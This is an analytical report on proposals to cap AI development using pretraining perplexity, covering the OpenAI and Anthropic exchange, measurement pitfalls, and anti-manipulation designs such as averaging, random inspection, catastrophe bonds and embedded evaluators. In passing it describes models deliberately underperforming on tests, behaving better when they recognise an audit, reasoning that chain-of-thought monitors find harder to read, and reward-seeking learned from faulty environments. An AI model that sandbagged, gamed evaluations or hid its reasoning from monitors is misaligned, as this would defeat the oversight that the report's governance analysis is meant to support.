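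Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a broader version. They wanted developers to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using Pachocki's measure for these limits.

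Tests of hacking or biology skills require a model that can already follow instructions and use tools. Developers can measure text prediction earlier, during pretraining, so a limit on it could take effect before they have trained the model for any particular task.

### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads text one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

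L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, the log-perplexity L, is about 0.80. Perplexity is e^L, or about 2.2 here, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss" or "loss". They measure it on held-out text, which is text kept out of the model's training data.

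OpenAI published these values, measured on its own internal code. The perplexities assume natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
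| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities, not yet known |

OpenAI may reach the last row soon. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November at 0.732. Another improvement of the same size would bring OpenAI to about 0.70.

Pachocki argues for using this number because important abilities have appeared as it fell, often without anyone predicting them. Ordinary tests become useless once models pass them, and nobody writes a test for an ability they haven't thought of. He also fears that AI will start making discoveries about pretraining. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before they began solving them one after another, and he thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining could begin as soon as 2027.

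The same history makes it hard to choose a threshold. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, so the window from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, also questions how much the fall to 0.76 had to do with the mathematics results, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

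Equal steps in log-perplexity may not be equal steps in ability either. Even a perfect predictor could not reach zero, because text contains details that can't be predicted, such as a name that a programmer picked on a whim. Nobody knows how high this floor is. If it were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 13 percent. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits could allow increasingly large leaps.

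### The same model with different tokens

Log-perplexity is an average per token, but developers use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. One tokenizer might treat "unpredictable" as a single token, while another splits it into three.

Suppose a model needs an average of 0.25 bits to encode each byte of a text. A byte is usually one character in English text or computer code. If the model's tokens average 4 bytes, it needs 1 bit per token, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. If they average 4.5 bytes, it needs 1.125 bits per token, or 0.78. Although the model predicts the text equally well in both cases, it is inside the window where OpenAI expects new abilities with the shorter tokens and appears to be well short of it with the longer ones.

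The usual repair is to report bits per byte:

bits per byte = L/(0.693 × average bytes per token)

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts the result to bits. Both versions of the model then score 0.25, because a text has the same number of bytes however it is divided into tokens.

Different tokenizers may distort comparisons even between one company's models. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on average, GPT-4o's reading of about 0.90 would have been about 0.86 under the old tokenizer. An uncorrected graph would then understate the progress between the two models.

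Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, its test text. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described as roughly comparable to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Suleyman acknowledged that access to OpenAI's test text was a special case, and suggested that developers might need bits per byte and different test texts for wider comparisons.

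A limit measured in bits per byte still depends on which text is chosen. A model trained mainly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mainly on books, so it would reach a limit based on code sooner. OpenAI warns that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, because of their training data. A developer could also keep a model's bits per byte above the limit by leaving out training data that resembles the test text.

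Publishing the test text would let outsiders check the measurements, but the text could then end up in training data. Models trained on it would predict it better without becoming more capable, and might reach the limit too early. Keeping the text secret would require outsiders to trust whoever holds it. Another concern is sample size. OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of its graph might be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubted this.

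Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for the first Claude model, in March 2023, to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. A limit of 0.70 that did not specify the text and the units would have stopped Claude before its first release.

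### Better models with the same loss

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan praised OpenAI for sharing its data and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss measures a model after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks, and this can make it far more capable without changing the loss of the base model underneath. Kaplan compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

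| Model | Loss, as measured by its developer | AECI |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI's public index gives o1 and o3 similar scores of 142.67 and 147.06, so their ranking does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Epoch AI also estimates that the best scores rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier, yet OpenAI's loss hardly changed between the two models.

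Among newer models, too, a lower loss may not mean greater ability. According to 机器之心, an internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI score of 175.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher loss, 0.243, and a slightly higher score, 177.4. The difference in scores is too small to mean much, but a limit set between those two losses probably would not have separated the more dangerous model from the safer one.

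The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, without a comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The better base models may have abilities that the index misses or that further training has yet to bring out. Lower loss may also add less to ability than it used to. METR's comparison does not show which explanation is correct, and they would justify very different limits.

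Kaplan says that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. Developers can probably make something capable from a base model with a low loss. Before letting a company continue, though, a regulator would most want to know whether the finished model is weak, and a higher loss is not good evidence that it is.

The GPT-4.5 example is a weaker objection to the proposal if the limit is meant to restrict what developers could build later. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and the training that produced o3 might have made it stronger than o3. It could then make sense to stop the better base model first, although the limit would still not have restricted o3.

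### How a developer could raise its loss

A limit on loss would give developers an unusual incentive. They normally want loss to be as low as possible, but under a limit they would want a reading high enough to let them continue. Kaplan argues that they could raise it cheaply without weakening the finished model, in ways such as these:

- **Changing the end of pretraining.** Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as pretraining finishes, which lowers its loss. They could change how they do this and leave some of the improvement for later training.
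- **Changing the training objective.** A developer could add other goals to next-token prediction, or use a method such as text diffusion, which does not generate text strictly one token after another. The standard measure would then describe the model less well.
- **Leaving the test text in an unfamiliar format.** A model predicts text less accurately when it is laid out differently from its training data, even if it understands the contents equally well.

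Using an unfamiliar format is reporting manipulation, since the model stays the same. The changes to training are harder to classify, because they produce a different base model but don't make the finished model less dangerous. A developer might also have a good reason for any of these changes.

Kaplan's main point is that a worse loss reading wouldn't reduce a company's sales, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look weaker on an index of finished abilities, a company would have to either sell a worse product or lie about its scores, which auditors could more easily discover. In the model of manipulation from the start of this report, k is very low for loss. If B stays at 8 and k falls from 1 to 0.01, the distance over which manipulation is worthwhile grows from 4 points to 40.

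GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger internal model differ in loss by only 0.029, so a trick that raised the newer model's measured loss by 0.03 could make it look like the older one. Kaplan does not claim that any developer has done this, and developers have had no reason to, since no limit exists.

Pachocki points out that many research teams have worked hard to optimise perplexity, and that doing so has kept producing gains in general intelligence. This is good evidence that perplexity remains a useful measure when researchers try to lower it. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if they wanted to keep it high, because hardly anyone has had a reason to try.

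### Would a limit encourage riskier training?

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards reinforcement learning. A company that could not build a better base model might take a smaller, cheaper one and train it much more on tasks. It might even move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

He thinks this could make models less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, each of which rewards a model for doing well at some task. If one rewards the wrong thing, training can teach the model to pursue a high score by whatever means work. Some recent incidents in which models misbehaved were connected with faulty environments.

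As further evidence, Kaplan gave scores from automated audits of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, for four Claude models that went through post-training together. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so behaviour improved as the base models became larger and stronger.

This is weak support for the claim, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. The comparison also doesn't test the claim directly, which would require giving a small model enough extra reinforcement learning to match a large one and comparing how the two behaved.

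OpenAI worries that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which would leave less for chain-of-thought monitors to check. It found that models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan concedes much of OpenAI's concern, but answers that developers can also build better monitors from better base models. Pachocki expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with improvements in pretraining.

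Both risks seem real, and no published experiment shows which is larger. A limit on pretraining alone would reduce the risk that worries OpenAI and might increase the one that worries Anthropic.

### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add measurements of what finished models can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, these would include a broad index such as ECI and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Developers would also track how much AI was speeding up AI research and how involved people still were. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and developers would wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

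These measures would capture improvements from reinforcement learning that loss does not. If a developer heavily trained a small base model and the training worked, the model would still score high on the index. But the score would come later, when the company already had the finished model and perhaps a commercial need to use it. A broad index also has the problems described earlier, including tests that become too easy and models that may deliberately underperform.

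Anthropic's preference for an index is not obviously self-serving, because a common limit on AECI would probably constrain Anthropic first, judging by released models. Its Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Anthropic also had no score for OpenAI's unreleased November model.

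### The case for tracking loss anyway

Pachocki had already named several of the weaknesses that Kaplan later discussed, including that companies are hard to compare and that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. He asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the argument against a limit on loss alone doesn't apply to his whole proposal. The two companies disagree mostly about how heavily the limits should rely on loss.

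Ajeya Cotra of METR said that in many possible schemes for slowing AI development, perplexity would be a natural quantity to track and use as the basis for limits. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, was unsure it was exactly the right measure but thought it was much better than training compute alone. If a better algorithm lets a company reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, perplexity still measures how good the base model is.

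Some of the technical objections also matter less if each company only compares its new models with its old ones. Mowshowitz argued that readings from a single family of models would be useful even if nobody could yet compare them across companies. Outsiders could infer from a steep fall that pretraining was speeding up. This is a good reason to publish the readings, but a weaker one for making them a trigger, since companies gain an incentive to distort them once something depends on the result.

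OpenAI's own graph shows that a trigger based only on loss could miss improvements in what models can do. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. During that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, an improvement that barely showed in their loss.

### What developers have agreed

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that the proposal did not include a first limit or a date. Pachocki forecast that new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not propose that range as the limit. The proposal also does not define the milestone. If developers had to invent a successor to chain-of-thought monitors before continuing, somebody would have to decide whether a new monitor was good enough, and companies waiting to train their next models would have a strong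 incentive to approve it.

Two days after the proposal, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* named no other developer that had agreed to it. Microsoft has since promised to share its pretraining progress on a common test text, and Anthropic has published its curve and offered to work on shared measures. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to having independent evaluators inside their companies. But by early December, there was no sign that they had agreed on a limit, a common test text or who would do the measuring.

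## Designs that make an indicator harder to manipulate

In the basic model of manipulation, an actor who gains B from being on the preferred side of a threshold manipulates if the honest reading lies within √(2B/k) points of the threshold. A designer can reduce B, raise k so that each point of movement is harder to achieve, add a penalty, or have someone else do the measuring. Each remedy has a drawback, often that the trigger reacts late or to the wrong thing.

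### Averaging over time

If a trigger uses a 30-day average, a trader who wants to move the average by 2 percent has to move one day's price by 60 percent, or move the price by 2 percent on each of the 30 days and pay for the push 30 times. Suppose setting off the trigger is worth B = 8 to the trader, and moving the price by d points for one day costs kd²/2, with k = 1. If the trader pushes the price every day, averaging shrinks the band in which manipulation is profitable from 4 points to √(8/15), or about 0.7.

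Averaging an indicator over time delays the trigger. Suppose a share that has traded at 100 for months falls overnight to 70 and stays there, and a bank must act when the 30-day average drops below 80. The average falls by one point a day, so the bank acts on the 21st day. A delay like this does little harm in a pay award, where an executive receives some shares a few weeks late, but a bank may not survive three weeks of withdrawals.

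Averaging also does not correct a distortion that persists without further effort. For example, cotton placed in an air sampler lowers every reading until somebody removes it.

### Graduated responses

Splitting one large consequence into several small ones reduces B at each threshold. In the original example, there were ten honest readings per point, passing was worth 8, and the 40 actors within 4 points of the threshold manipulated. With four thresholds, ten points apart and each worth 2, the band at each is √(2 × 2/1) = 2 points wide, so 80 actors manipulate in total instead of 40.

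That is twice as many people, but none of them moves a reading by more than 2 points, and each gets an undeserved benefit of 2 instead of 8, so the total falls from 320 to 160. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the rule turns into a slope, with no threshold for readings to bunch at.

Some actions are hard to divide into steps. A regulator can raise a bank's capital requirement in stages, but it has to either close a failing bank or leave it open. Mild early steps may also be too weak to serve the trigger's purpose. Even small steps can be worth a lot of money. The capital surcharge for the largest banks rises in steps, and banks still shrink at the end of the year to stay on a lower step.

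### Giving less weight to data that people can manipulate

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) concludes that when people can distort the data used for a decision, the decision should depend on those data less than the data seem to justify.

An example with two scholarship applicants shows why. Ann's ability is one point above average, and she never games the test. Bo has average ability but is good at gaming. Relative to the average award, a fair award would be 1 for Ann and 0 for Bo. The college pays w for each point of test score. Bo games harder when a point is worth more, which raises Bo's score by w. Ann therefore receives w, and Bo receives w × w.

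| Weight on the score (w) | Ann's award (fair: 1) | Bo's award (fair: 0) | Sum of squared errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A college that trusts the score completely does no better here than one that ignores it. The weights in the middle rows come from Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, in which ability and skill at gaming vary equally and are unrelated. A college would settle at a weight of 0.68 if it kept collecting new scores and re-estimating how much ability a point indicates. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, because rewarding each point less discourages Bo from gaming the score.

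The college then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though new data will favor raising it. People game less at that weight, so the scores become more informative and a fresh estimate would recommend 0.74. If the college raises the weight, the gaming returns. Competition makes a low weight harder to keep, since a lender that underuses credit scores will lose business to lenders that don't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might have to impose the flatter rule.

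Their model covers smooth rules, not thresholds, and it assumes that gaming produces nothing useful. If the skill of preparing for a test also helps students later, the advice can reverse. For a trigger, the model supports using a manipulable reading to start a closer examination, rather than letting it alone decide whether the commitment takes effect.

### Moving the pass mark

The economists Perez-Richet and Skreta study tests whose results people can falsify at a cost. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarizes their finding that the best test has a pass mark above the standard the examiner cares about, so even qualified candidates have to make an effort to pass.

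Suppose the true standard is 100, and again B = 8 and k = 1. The examiner sets the pass mark at 104. A candidate at 99 would have to inflate the score by 5 points at a cost of 12.5, which is more than B, and so doesn't try. A candidate at 101 needs only 3 points, at a cost of 4.5, and passes. Only qualified candidates pass, although those below 104 have to cheat to do so.

This wastes effort, and it fails a candidate at 102 who refuses to falsify anything. It also assumes that falsification is equally hard for everyone. Someone with k = 0.25 will falsify by up to 8 points, and so will pass from 96. Developers who want to avoid safeguards want low readings, so an AI trigger needs its margin below the dangerous level, with safeguards due before a model reaches it. Anthropic's first policy had such a margin, which the company later dropped.

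*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) discusses rules that give nobody a reason to falsify a score, which spares candidates the burden of doing so. Such a rule can let chance decide close cases. If a candidate gains 8 units of benefit by passing and loses 1 for each point it falsifies, cheating brings no gain as long as each extra point raises the chance of passing by no more than one-eighth. The chance must therefore rise from zero to certainty over at least eight points. Luck decides who passes within that range, and it would be hard to defend letting chance exempt a model from safeguards if that model might help build weapons.

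### Combining indicators

Suppose a test misses 20 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. A developer could use several such tests with independent errors.

| Action is due if | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Tests a developer must distort to avoid the action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The only test is positive | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| Either of two is positive | 4% | 19% | 2 |
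| Both of two are positive | 36% | 1% | 1 |
| At least two of three are positive | 10% | 3% | 2 |

A rule that acts when any one of several indicators crosses its threshold is hard to evade and misses few real cases, but it gives more false alarms. Requiring all the indicators to cross makes false alarms rare and makes it hard to trigger the action on purpose. The choice therefore depends on whether the designer is more worried about people evading the action or triggering it. McDonald's dual trigger for bank bonds and the 2019 change to swap contracts both require a second condition, because bondholders and swap buyers can gain by triggering the action.

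AI developers mostly have reason to avoid the action they committed to, which is an argument for letting any single indicator trigger it. But if ten independent tests each wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe models, about 65 percent of safe models would set off at least one, and a company that faced so many false alarms would soon want to change the rule. It is also hard to make the tests independent, because a model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test may do so on all ten.

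### Secret questions and surprise inspections

Examiners can keep test questions secret so that nobody can prepare a model for them. If they draw 40 tasks at random from a stock of 1,000, and a developer has seen 100 of those, only about four of the 40 will be familiar to the developer. But secrecy means that outsiders cannot judge whether the questions are fair, and examiners have to keep writing new ones as old ones leak. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a developer from stopping a test early.

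A related design keeps people uncertain about what will count. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how randomised rewards can reduce gaming.

Random inspection deters manipulation by raising the expected penalty, F, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Manipulation stops being profitable once F reaches the gain from it, B. If inspectors visit one time in five and discover the manipulation on half of those visits, the chance of being caught is 10 percent, so offsetting a gain of 8 requires a fine of 80. Legal fines can be far too low to do this. If a month's delay would cost a developer $100 million, New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would not deter the developer from manipulating the measurement to avoid that delay, even if inspectors caught every case.

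Choosing the measurement date afterwards is cheaper and works well against manipulation that relies on timing. A bank that cuts its lending for ten days around 31 December knows which day will count. If a regulator drew the day at random after the year ended, the chance of it falling within those ten days would be less than 3 percent. But the bank would have to keep usable records for every day, and the day drawn might not be typical of its year.

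### Thresholds that are costly to revise

Anthropic ended its promise to pause by changing the rule rather than the measurements, so better measurement would not have preserved the promise. A rule is harder to loosen if changes require an outside body's consent, or if they take effect too late to affect the decision at hand. With a 12-month delay, the earlier version of the security standard that Anthropic narrowed in May 2025 would have applied to Claude Opus 4.

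Preventing changes to a threshold also preserves its mistakes. A fixed compute threshold becomes more outdated every year as training gets more efficient. Delaying only the changes that loosen a rule would help, but people can disagree about which changes those are. For example, Beijing's 2016 revision of its red alerts loosened the rule for some kinds of smog and tightened it for others. A company will also promise less if it cannot easily take the promise back.

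Scheduled reviews are a compromise that allows revision but doesn't let the promisor choose when it happens. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed that lawmakers review the criteria for regulating developers at least once a year and eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds.

### Disaster bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money to the party the bond insures. The trigger is often a physical measurement that neither side can influence.

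The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in July 2017 and arranged matching swaps with insurers, for up to $425 million of cover for the world's poorest countries. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* gives the interest as 6.5 percentage points above Libor, a benchmark rate, on the safer bonds and 11.1 points on the riskier ones. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold:

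- at least 250 cases, with confirmed cases making up more than 20 percent of the total;
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- more than one country affected, with at least 20 deaths in each;
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an independent firm, AIR Worldwide.

The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 did not trigger the bonds. It had killed 2,169 people by the time GlobalCapital reported on it, but apparently too few of them in any other country. Michael Bennett of the World Bank told Strohecker, a Reuters journalist, that payment required a set number of confirmed cases or deaths in more than one country. The trigger was meant to identify when a poor country needed help with an epidemic, and Congo clearly did. Discretion worked better in this case, because the programme's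 separate cash fund, from which a committee could approve money within days, paid $50 million for the outbreak.

COVID-19 met the conditions. The growth condition first held on 31 March 2020, but AIR needed the following week's data to confirm it, so it did not report that every condition had been met until 17 April. The bonds and swaps paid out $195.84 million, which the programme divided among 64 countries. Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that this was more than the public money invested in the facility. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums.

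Critics called the scheme slow and expensive. The economist Lawrence Summers described it in a private email as "a dumb idea", according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The World Bank answers that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, 0.62 percent of the world total, so the money came early for them. That is fair, though countries that can afford few tests also report few cases. But 12 weeks is a long wait in an epidemic, since cases that double every week grow about 4,000-fold in that time. The Bank did not renew the cover when it ended in July 2020.

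Governments also supply the case counts, so people with an interest in the pandemic bonds' indicator had some control over it. The indicator for Jamaica's storm bond was harder for interested parties to control. The World Bank issued the bond in 2024 to give Jamaica $150 million of cover, and the trigger used a hurricane's path and central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. The US National Hurricane Center reports both, and AIR works out whether they meet the terms.

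When Hurricane Beryl hit in 2024, the prime minister declared all of Jamaica a disaster area, but the country's catastrophe bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure did not fall quite far enough (Insurance Journal, *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says*, 2025). The bond paid the full $150 million after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 (World Bank, 2025). Jamaica kept the design when it obtained $200 million of new cover in May 2026, and investors wanted more of the bonds than the World Bank had first planned to sell (World Bank, 2026).

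Beryl shows the drawback of using an indicator that nobody controls, since air pressure is only a rough guide to how many homes a storm destroys. A bond that paid according to actual damage would have less basis risk, but somebody would have to count the damage first, which would delay payment, and Jamaica would gain from a high figure.

### Putting evaluators inside AI companies

No instrument can measure the danger of an AI model remotely, as a weather service measures a storm, but the readings can be taken out of the developer's control. China did this for city pollution readings by automating the monitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how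 it trains them.

Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Later that month, executives of six large technology companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly, but said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that condition because, according to *Anthropic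 is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), it is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

Nothing suggests that this has influenced Accenture's findings. But pollution readings were lower in Chinese cities that gave their monitoring firms other contracts, which suggests that such ties can affect results. METR avoids the problem by taking no money from AI companies, although critics including David Sacks question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

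A safety evaluation is also harder to manipulate if the company can't choose its evaluator. Suppose five evaluators would each independently approve a doubtful safety report with a probability of 50 percent. A company that could try all five would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one willing to approve it. To prevent this, Anthropic's proposals for legislation, as The Decoder describes them, would require evaluators without financial ties to the developer and a system for rating and assigning them.

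Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. But a published review can still leave out a great deal, as METR's did when Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence on the acceleration of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

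Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, an evaluator who depends on interviews would learn less from them.

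Access to a company's records should work best against manipulation that involves no false figures. An evaluator with this access can see how often the company ran a test, which result it reported, how much computation it allowed, and whether it left a strong internal model out of the comparison. These checks don't require a scientific breakthrough.

Establishing whether the test measures the danger is much harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings in which researchers test a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposed federal framework, whose audits would rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Embedded evaluators can therefore make a reading harder to manipulate without doing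 much about basis risk.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Its record is mixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 19 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, most of them unrelated to the main causes, according to Cyprus Mail's *Wall Street banks push Fed to lock in supervisory overhaul before 2028* (2026). In 2013, the US Federal Reserve abandoned a milder, non-binding type of finding, which two former officials said banks had mostly ignored. The Fed has since brought it back, and banks want assurances that supervisors won't make these findings binding just because a bank fails to act.

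An AI company can likewise ignore an evaluator who has no power over it. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposed law would require tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and would let regulators block a release, or even internal training, if they considered the risk unacceptable. That power would make the tests harder to ignore, but it would also give companies more to gain by influencing whoever runs them.

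Illinois has gone further than other states by making independent audits compulsory. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have one every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The delay leaves time to train auditors and develop methods. But a year is a long time in this industry. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so a yearly auditor could check whether a developer had followed its procedures, but might not see a particular model until the company had been using it for months.
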